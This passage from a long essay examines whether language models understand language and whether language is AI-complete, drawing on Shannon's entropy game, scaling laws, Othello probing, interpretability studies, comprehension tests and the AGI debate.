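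Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, take a position between Piantadosi and his critics. They hold that linguists can learn a lot from language models, but that the models don't replace linguistic theories, which still give the best account of what speakers know. Some of the critics doubt that this is a middle position and think Futrell and Mahowald are on Piantadosi's side.

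Futrell and Mahowald's best argument is that a system trained on strings of words can learn about more than strings of words. They point out that people learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that people know only about sounds. In an example they cite, researchers trained networks to turn statements into yes/no questions, and the networks learned to move the first auxiliary, which is the wrong rule. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks to predict text using the same data, and these learned the right rule. The goal of training can therefore matter as much as the data.

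Researchers can also look for grammatical structure inside a model. Kallini and colleagues gave their GPT-2 models the beginning of a sentence, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one, and copied part of the network's internal activity from the plural version into the singular one. When they copied the right part, the model predicted a plural marker for the verb despite the singular subject. This worked almost every time in the models trained on nearly normal English. Those models represented the subject's number and used it to choose the marker, which is more than memorizing common phrases.

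### Machines and children again

Machines can learn grammar without having it built in. The designers of GPT-2 and its successors gave them no rules about phrases, auxiliaries or reflexives, and the models learned to handle all of them from text. The networks do have inductive biases, including a bias toward local patterns, but these are much more general than the inborn grammar that linguists proposed. Current models still make mistakes in rare constructions and in languages with little text. For widely written languages, though, there is no longer a serious argument that statistical learning can't acquire grammar.

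Whether children learn grammar this way is still open, but the answer doesn't affect whether machines can have language. The models that come closest to adult performance were trained on hundreds of thousands of times more language than a child hears, and models trained on a realistic amount learn more slowly than children, even after several passes through it. Children may have inborn knowledge of grammar, but the models' failure doesn't show that children need it, because they may instead have a better general way of learning that nobody has yet built into a network. A model that learned as fast as a child from one pass through only what a child hears would show that inborn grammar is unnecessary.

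## Why predicting text demands knowledge

Language models learn grammar and facts from text because both make the next word easier to predict. The people who called language AI-complete unintentionally gave a good reason to train machines on it. Their claim suggests that a perfect predictor of text would need general intelligence, so training a network to predict text better should move it toward general intelligence, even if it never gets there.

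### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), set out to measure how predictable English is by estimating its entropy, the average number of bits of new information in each character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies reduces it to 4.03, and accounting for the previous two letters reduces it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he used people, who have an enormous implicit knowledge of what tends to come next.

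His subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. After "a small oblong rea", the subject correctly guessed the next ten characters, "ding lamp" and the space after it. After "on the d", the subject correctly guessed the rest of "desk". Spelling helps, but so does knowing that people have reading lamps and put them on desks. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the writer had more choice about how to continue.

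In another version, the subject kept guessing until each character was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. He pointed out that this list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who guessed in exactly the same way could use it to recover the text. When the guesser is good, the list consists mostly of 1s and takes very few bits to write down. Let qᵢ be the share of characters that the subject gets on guess i. For an ideal guesser, the entropy F satisfies

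Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down the guess numbers, and the left-hand side is the lowest entropy that could produce them. With four preceding letters, Shannon's subject was right on the first guess 51 times in 100. With 100 preceding letters, the subject was right 80 times in 100, and the formula put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. This range is rough because the sample was small and people aren't ideal guessers.

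### Compression as a test of AI

*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed using prediction in place of the Turing test. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as filling in the blank in "Roses are ___". A program that gives a text x the probability M(x) can compress it to about −log₂ M(x) bits, so the size of the compressed file measures how well the program predicts, without a human judge.

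In a later essay, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Mahoney showed how to turn a predictor into a conversation partner. Suppose a machine can calculate the probability P(s) that people would produce any given string s. When someone asks it a question q, the probability of each possible answer a is

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. A machine that chose its answers with these probabilities would reply just as people do. This is a better reduction than the one that turns a perfect conversation partner into a proof checker, because nobody has to assume at the outset that the machine can answer questions. It only has to predict text, and some text consists of questions and answers.

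The machine would also make people's mistakes. If most people get a question wrong, a perfect predictor assigns most of the probability to the wrong answer. But perfect prediction sometimes takes more than human ability. Mahoney's example is a long string of zeros encrypted with a standard cipher. It looks random to anyone without the key, and a program would have to guess the key or break the cipher to compress it. Perfect prediction is therefore a poor definition of human-level intelligence, but a predictor can learn a great deal before either problem matters.

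In 1999 no program came close. The best one Mahoney tested compressed *Alice in Wonderland* to 1.86 bits per character and *Far from the Madding Crowd* to 1.94. He also scrambled the books by swapping letters, words or phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning. Ten years later he still considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabeled text alone. He recommended a gigabyte of Wikipedia as the test, partly because he thought that with far more text, programs would just count how often each sentence occurred. Developers have since used thousands of times as much text, but counting sentences would not have worked well, because most sentences are new.

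### What one pronoun is worth

The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which a model is surprised by each piece of text. For a text of T words, w₁ to w_T, it is

H = −(1/T) Σ log₂ M(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

This is the average of the errors described earlier for "The cashier opened the register". Over a long enough text, no model's average can fall below the entropy of the language. Any excess comes from patterns the model hasn't learned.

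In the sentence "The piano wouldn't go through the doorway because it was too narrow, so the builder came back to measure the ___," a model that has learned only grammar might give "piano" and "doorway" a probability of 0.5 each. One that has also learned how objects fit through openings might give "doorway" 0.9, which reduces the error on that word from 1 bit to about 0.15. If such a choice comes up once in 1,000 words, the average reduction is less than 0.001 bits per word. At one bit per character, the total error on English text is about 5.5 bits per word including the space, so resolving the pronoun reduces it by about one part in 6,500.

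Suppose a choice between "is" and "are" comes up once in 20 words. The same improvement in probability then saves 0.042 bits per word, 50 times as much as for the pronoun. Grammar and very common facts therefore influence the weights much more at first. Rare kinds of reasoning matter more once the model has learned the common patterns. Learning them takes a large model and a great deal of text, such as a trillion words, in which the choice about the pronoun comes up a billion times.

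In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) saw something similar when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its predictions from a short stretch of preceding text soon became nearly as good as they would get. Predictions that depended on thousands of earlier characters improved much more slowly.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler example. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave sentences like this to Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose the more common "a". Models in between did better as they got larger, and the one with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. On a similar task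 with "is" and "are", some of the smaller models could work out the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

A low average error can hide many failures. Mahoney argues in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a person does is equivalent to solving AI. Scheibner and colleagues found that four models with between one and eight billion parameters fell within Shannon's range when given 100 characters of web text. These small models have nothing like general intelligence, but Shannon's range is too wide to show what they lack. A difference of 0.1 bits per character, a small part of that range, is as large as the combined gain from about 650 separate skills like resolving a pronoun.

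### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, its training text and the computing power they use. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more useful version in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The researchers estimated the constants from experiments with hundreds of models. The exponents α and β are both roughly a third, so halving either of the last two terms takes about eight times as many parameters or tokens. This made progress expensive, but companies could estimate roughly how much a given budget would reduce the cross-entropy.

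Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training text matters about as much as model size, and that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Developers have since gone far beyond that ratio, because a smaller model costs less to run once trained. Meta's Llama-3-70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. The formula still predicts only average error, not which skills the next reduction in error will bring.

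### A board inside the network

A model might reduce its error just by learning more word associations. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks learn anything more structured by training a small GPT model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million random games, with no mention of the rules or the board.

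After training, the Othello model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also altered the internal activity to represent the board with one disc flipped. The predicted moves changed to suit the new board. In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised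 Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes also worked if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, and their internal representations of the board were very similar. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%.

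There is also good evidence that these models learn less than the whole game. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello models a little extra training to reproduce the full board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This is about what one would expect, since predicting legal moves doesn't require a model to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves.

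Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It accurately predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers were badly wrong and implied a different law for each sample of solar systems.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the model's design. The original model had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, with nothing to show that neighboring tokens meant neighboring places. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data. The new model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Kepler did, when it was given a long stretch of past positions, but it learned to represent Newton's forces when it was given only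 the last few. Training on prediction favors whatever predicts well, and an ellipse is good enough for predicting a planet's next position. Predicting text about physics is more demanding, because the same law also has to help with falling apples and exam questions.

### Recall, arithmetic and rhyme

Language models are much harder to analyze than Othello models, because nobody has a complete list of what they might represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas. The team traced how features affect one another, then tested their account by suppressing some features or activating others.

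Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The researchers found a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, but they also found a two-step route in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

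Academic citations show more directly why this sort of structure helps with prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps the model add numbers ending in 6 and 9. It was also active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Addition makes the year in a citation easier to predict, even though nobody had asked the model to add anything.

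The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

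These examples are selected successes, as Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and found planned words in only about half of the poems. Later studies support some kinds of planning better than others. Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" in Qwen-3 before the model produced "a" or "an", and suppressing them made the correct "an" less likely. But in couplets, even the larger Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead.

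In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reported planning in all 23 language models they tested, some with only a billion parameters. They altered a model's internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line to favor a different rhyme, and the second line usually changed to match. That result alone doesn't establish planning, because the change might only have altered the model's record of the word it had to rhyme with. To test this, they also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading up to it.

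*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports more limited evidence of planning. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, information about the coming rhyme could be read from the activity at the line break, but changing that activity affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to draw on the last word of the first line. Planning a whole line around its final word therefore seems to be less common than finding a rhyme in advance, but the results on recall and arithmetic don't depend on such planning. Together with the Othello experiments, those results show that training on prediction can produce internal structure well beyond word associations, though often mixed with shortcuts. They don't establish whether this structure amounts to understanding.

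### What prediction leaves out

Some knowledge never gets into text. Mahoney's examples are how to swim and how to recognize a particular person's face. He thought a machine could learn from words anything a written test could check, just as a blind person can learn that the sky is blue. That may be true in principle, but only if somebody writes the information down, and people rarely state what their readers already know. They also tend to publish results without the work behind them. A journal prints the finished proof but not the weeks of failed attempts, which might be more useful for training a model to do mathematics.

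The other limitation is that prediction gives every token the same weight. In a 500-word solution to a math problem, the final answer may be a single word, so getting it wrong adds little to the total error. When a model is trained with rewards instead, its score can depend entirely on whether the answer is right. The model also learns from its own attempts, so it can pick up ways of checking and correcting its work that people seldom write down.

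Much of the reasoning ability of current models comes from this later training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported taking a model trained on prediction and rewarding it mainly for correct answers, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps.

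Training with rewards still depends on what the model has already learned from text. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, and training can then make the successful approach more likely. A network with random weights would produce gibberish every time and have no successes to learn from.

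## Did language models refute the AI-completeness claim or sidestep it?

Three statements about language models all look plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Understanding language requires general intelligence.
2. Language models understand language.
3. Language models lack general intelligence.

If understanding language is AI-complete, it requires general intelligence, so chatbots either have general intelligence or don't understand what they read. People who find both conclusions unbelievable must give up the AI-completeness claim or say that it was only ever about perfect mastery of language.

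### Whether AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots had crossed the line between narrow and general intelligence. Earlier AI programs did only the tasks their engineers had chosen. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. A chatbot will attempt almost any task that can be described in words, including one invented on the spot, such as finding "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters. They compared chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer. They admitted that the chatbots of 2023 made up citations and got simple arithmetic wrong.

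Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in an early 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few people achieve it. They point out that we credit other people with general intelligence based only on what they say and do, and that nobody can do every cognitive task.

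In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, a machine could converse perfectly by looking up each reply in a gigantic table, and nobody would call that intelligent. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible texts of 1,000 characters, so the table would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks the example still supports his point. He is right about the definition, but a language model is far too small to store a reply to everything, and the experiments on Othello and on journal years show that such networks compute some things rather than look them up. Maudlin also argues that the same behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in a person, because we know that other people work much as we do.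 That seems reasonable, and it makes evidence about how the models work internally more important.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that a model's training to predict text is enough to explain what it does, so there is no need to suppose any intelligence. But the training method explains very little about why a model gets one question right and another wrong. By the same reasoning, evolution and the firing of neurons would be enough to explain human conversation.

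In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish this. They cite an experiment in which language models and people often agreed when judging the reliability of news sources, but the models were confident even where the evidence was thin and people held back. They also complain that models have no lasting goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept that models mostly wait to be given a task, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked.

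Part of the dispute is about what counts as general intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, noticed that Chen and colleagues define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then exempt machines from tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Current chatbots know far more than such an adult but also make mistakes that few adults would, so whether they meet this definition depends on how much the mistakes count.

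Even if the best models of late 2026 have general intelligence, the AI-completeness claim holds only if models had it as soon as they understood language. ChatGPT could explain a story or summarize a letter in 2022, years before chatbots could handle long programming tasks. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared the announcement by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig to a belief attributed to Marvin Minsky in the 1960s, that computer vision would take a summer to solve. The comparison was fair for the models of 2023, so either they didn't understand what they read or understanding it didn't require general intelligence.

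### The octopus and the bear

The best-known argument that computers can't understand language is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives notes in Chinese. He follows a rulebook in a language he knows to arrange Chinese characters into replies. The replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle says nobody does. He concluded that a computer, which also just follows rules for handling symbols, has syntax but no meaning.

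Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that neural networks now do things, such as recognizing faces, that Searle considered specific to biological brains. This undermines some of what Searle believed about brains, but not his Chinese room argument. Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so no program's success could prove him wrong. For the same reason, his argument puts no limit on what a program can do, and with a good enough rulebook the room could answer questions about AI research too.

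Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a claim that is easier to test. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. The expression "It's cold in here" might be paired with a request to close the window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A model trained only on text sees the expressions but never the intentions behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

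Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller put much the same question to the language model GPT-2 in December 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

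A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal of it, whereas the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had seen only messages between two people. They could answer that repeating good advice doesn't require understanding it, but then the bear question no longer tests understanding. Their argument also covers only systems that learn from text alone. Developers now train many models on images as well and reward them for useful answers, which gives the models some evidence about what people want.

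Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. Nobody can point to justice, and a "postage stamp" could be a barcode or, among intelligent ants, a smell. People would still recognize it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. A model can learn these relations from text because human thinking produced the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon.

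Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like. But they argue that people understood the word "water" even when they lacked part of its meaning, because they didn't yet know it was H₂O. This is a good answer for "stamp" and "justice". It is less convincing for "tickle", an example from *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), because so much of what people know about tickling is how it feels.

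Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to prove that relations between words are never enough. He treats a language as a one-to-one matching L: K → W between a set of concepts K and a set of words W, together with a table P that gives the probability of each word in each context. His argument, which he calls an "ambiguity barrier", goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine two communities, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts.
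2. They might still have the same number of concepts, and therefore of words.
3. Their tables of probabilities might also be almost exactly the same.
4. The sounds of words are arbitrary, so both communities might use the same ones.
5. A model trained on human text would then be the same as one trained on ant text, so it couldn't tell whether its words stood for human concepts or ant concepts.

Step 3 is the weak point. Nissani defends it with the slogan "what exists, is possible", but the existence of the human table doesn't show that a completely different world could produce the same one. The ants would have to write text with the same patterns as every human textbook, recipe and quarrel. If one of their words behaved exactly like "seven" in every sum, it is hard to see what else it could mean.

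Some ambiguity of this kind is possible, though. People in a mirror image of our world could write nearly the same books, so a model might not be able to tell from text alone which hand is the left one. A single labelled photograph would settle it, and even without one, a model could learn that two left turns make a person face the other way. Piantadosi and Hill cite research by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples to match their words to the things those words describe. This suggests that the models had already learned most of the relevant relations from text.

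### Testing comprehension

If language models don't understand what they read, they should get simple questions about it wrong. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 40 questions. One asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy, given the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". Dentella and colleagues put each question to seven models six times, asking for a one-word answer in half of the trials, and compared the answers with those of 400 people. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, and Falcon and Llama 2 were right 66% of the time. The seven models together did no better than chance, while people got about 90% right. Some of the mistakes were very odd. Given that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Google's Gemini gave no definite answer about whether anyone had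 read to Franck, partly on the grounds that there was no information about what John was reading.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked real understanding of language. But the average score of seven models is weak evidence about the best one, and some of the questions were unfair. In one, Steve hugs Molly, Molly kisses Donna, and the reader has to say whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is "no", though a reader might reasonably assume that Donna kissed her back. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) found that 40% of the questions were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Both people and the weakest models did worse on these questions.

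Goldberg and colleagues also gave the questions to 120 more people. Those who could look back at the text got 85% right, while those who couldn't got 73%, which was worse than Falcon's 76% and GPT-4's 81% on one-word answers. People who can reread are the fairer comparison, because a language model can use the whole text while it answers, although Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural. By that standard, GPT-4 was slightly behind, but one of OpenAI's newer o1 models got all 40 questions right. The test is small enough that a model that failed 7% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. But the result is clearly inconsistent with the idea that these sentences are beyond any language model.

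Two members of the original team then helped to compare three models with 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages, in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026). In English, people got 94% of the answers right, Grok-3 91%, GPT-4o 82% and DeepSeek-V3 75%. GPT-4o did about as well as people in Spanish, as did DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. In Japanese, people got 98% right and the models only 51% to 59%. A shortage of training data can't easily explain this gap, since there is plenty of Japanese text. The results show that comprehension can vary greatly between languages, but they don't show how well current models would do, because none of the three was among the best by late 2026.

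A wrong answer doesn't always mean a lack of understanding. Many people first read "While Ravi was eating the fish swam past" as saying that Ravi was eating the fish, and have to start again. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that both people and language models struggle with such sentences, and that some models' results closely tracked people's. A right answer can be misleading too. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which the model BERT had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. It did nearly as well as people, partly because words such as "not" gave away the answer. When researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

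More recent failures involve what a speaker wants rather than who did what to whom. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares users' actual thoughts during conversations with chatbots with what models infer. In one example, GPT-5.4 took a user's "it" to mean some switches the chatbot had just explained, when the user was still worried about licensing. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a user's frustration with an overlong answer for approval. By Bender and Koller's definition, these are failures to understand, because the models recovered the wrong intention. But they are selected examples, and a person reading the same conversation might have made some of the same mistakes.

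### Language without general intelligence

Perhaps, then, models do understand most of what they read, and understanding doesn't require general intelligence. One argument for this divides language ability into two parts. Formal competence is command of the rules of a language, and functional competence is the ability to use it to reason, apply knowledge and act in the world. Kyle Mahowald, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues apply this distinction to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). Mitchell and Krakauer used the same distinction in 2022, when they wrote that language models had extraordinary formal competence but lacked the concepts needed for humanlike functional competence.

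The distinction draws on evidence about the brain. After a severe stroke, some people can hardly speak or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and play chess. In brain scans of healthy adults, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to arithmetic. This is good evidence that people can think without language. But the AI-completeness claim is that language needs general intelligence. A counterexample to that would be someone who could follow any conversation but reasoned badly about everything else, not a stroke patient who can reason but can't follow a sentence.

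The scans are more relevant, because they suggest that the brain processes sentences with partly separate systems. But understanding a story like the one about the robbery at Mario's takes more than decoding its sentences. To work out why the waiter might hand over the money, a reader presumably also uses parts of the brain that do other kinds of thinking.

Language models provide more direct evidence. Small ones learn a good deal of grammar while knowing very little about the world, so formal competence doesn't require general intelligence. Functional competence is harder to separate from general intelligence. Following ordinary text takes broad knowledge and some ability to draw conclusions, but not every ability that makes up general intelligence. The chatbots of 2023 and early 2024 could usually explain why a character in a story was angry, but they couldn't reliably finish a half-hour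 programming task. Someone who denies that the chatbots understood the story has to name a question about it that they would have got wrong, and such questions were already becoming hard to find for ordinary stories.

The perfect score on the questions about who deceived or kissed whom is a reason not to take this too far. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, and the sentences mainly require a reader to keep careful track of several people. GPT-4 made mistakes on them even though its vocabulary covered every word. The models differ in other ways too, but the improvement suggests that some of what people call comprehension is reasoning. If fixing the remaining failures also requires better reasoning, or a better sense of what people want, the AI-completeness claim could be right about the last part of language ability even though it is wrong about most of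 it.

### What people claimed before 2020

A defender of the claim can say that "AI-complete" always referred to complete mastery, and that useful fluency takes much less. This is a fair reading of some early statements. In 1988 Mallery expected useful programs long before a full solution to language, and the Jargon File's 1991 entry was about matching human intelligence. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that language models might become "important components of an eventual full-scale solution", though they denied that the models were close to such a solution.

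Others made stronger claims. In 1962 Bar-Hillel ruled out human-quality machine translation even for scientific papers. In 2018 the *New York Times* quoted Gary Marcus as saying that AI systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose", and Oren Etzioni as saying that they were a long way from human common sense. Schubert's "last, great barrier" of 2019 included natural conversation about arbitrary topics, not just the most difficult parts of it. Saying now that these people meant only perfect mastery would be a retreat from their claims. Marcus, at least, hasn't retreated, since he still denies that the models have general intelligence. His phrase "a really long way" is also too vague to be clearly false.

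The AI effect is people's tendency to decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. The Winograd schemas look like another, since the organizers of the challenge decided that the schemas didn't require common sense only after language models had solved them, but the organizers had some good reasons for changing their minds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse some researchers of the opposite, redefining AGI so that existing systems qualify, and note that this has often happened alongside growing commercial incentives.

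By a strict standard, machines still haven't mastered language. The best translation systems of 2026 rendered nurses who hold a men's record as women, and chatbots misjudge what users want. Many of the most advanced models also write with constructions that English grammar allows but people rarely use and find hard to follow, according to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026). Training that makes a model good at programming or mathematics doesn't necessarily reward it for writing clearly.

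Language models sidestepped the strict claim that a machine can't completely master language before AGI. They can translate a contract, answer questions about it and explain it to a child without complete mastery, and the claim leaves open how soon a machine can do such things. The strict claim therefore survives, but language models refuted the forecast that machines would be unable to do these tasks until nearly everything else was solved.

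### Facts and the word "understand"

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a definition that would turn much of this debate into a matter of counting. They define a subject as a set of questions, some more likely to come up than others. Let a(q) be a system's answer to a question q, and let S(q, a(q)) be its score, between 0 and 1. The system understands the subject if

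E[S(q, a(q))] ≥ PG and Pr[S(q, a(q)) = 0] ≤ RID.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test of understanding sets a passing grade (PG), such as 0.7, for the average score, and a maximum chance (RID), such as 0.001, of giving a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0. Wrong answers and "I don't know" are allowed, as they are for people. In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham thought that most language models understood narrow subjects such as capital cities, but failed on broader ones because they gave too many ridiculous answers.

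The limit on ridiculous answers is hard to check. To be 95% confident that a system gives ridiculous answers to fewer than one in 1,000 questions, a tester would have to ask it about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Most comprehension tests are much too short for this. People would also disagree about which answers are ridiculous, but they could at least see where they disagreed.

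Several of the disputes are about facts that such tests could settle. Researchers can measure how often current models misread what users want, and whether a stranger reading the same conversation would do better. They can repeat the Japanese test with newer models. They can train a model on text alone and count how many labelled pictures it needs before it can pick out a coconut. Whether current models have general intelligence is also partly a factual question, once people agree on which tasks count and how well a machine has to do them.

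No test could settle the dispute over the Chinese room, because Searle and Havlík could agree about every answer the room gives and still disagree about whether it understands Chinese. If intelligence is an inner state that makes discernment possible, as Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* suggests, even a perfect exam result wouldn't show whether a machine is intelligent. These disagreements may matter a great deal for how people should treat machines, but they don't affect which tasks the machines can do.

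A 2022 survey combined both kinds of disagreement in one question. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, it asked researchers who work on language whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% said yes and 49% said no. Some of those who said no probably expected such models to keep failing at tasks that people find easy, while others would have said no however well the models did. The answers don't show how many people were in each group.

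## Expert forecasts of language milestones

Bar-Hillel and Schubert wrote that machines would struggle with language for a very long time. Surveys are better evidence than a few quotations of what most AI researchers expected, at least from 2016 onward. That year, machine-learning researchers gave AI an even chance of translating as well as an amateur by 2024, writing a good school essay by 2026 and doing a surgeon's job by 2053. They gave a later date for their own job. Schubert's 2019 description of language as the "last, great barrier" therefore differed from the view in the field. However, the surveys covered particular tasks rather than complete mastery of language.

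### Who answered the surveys

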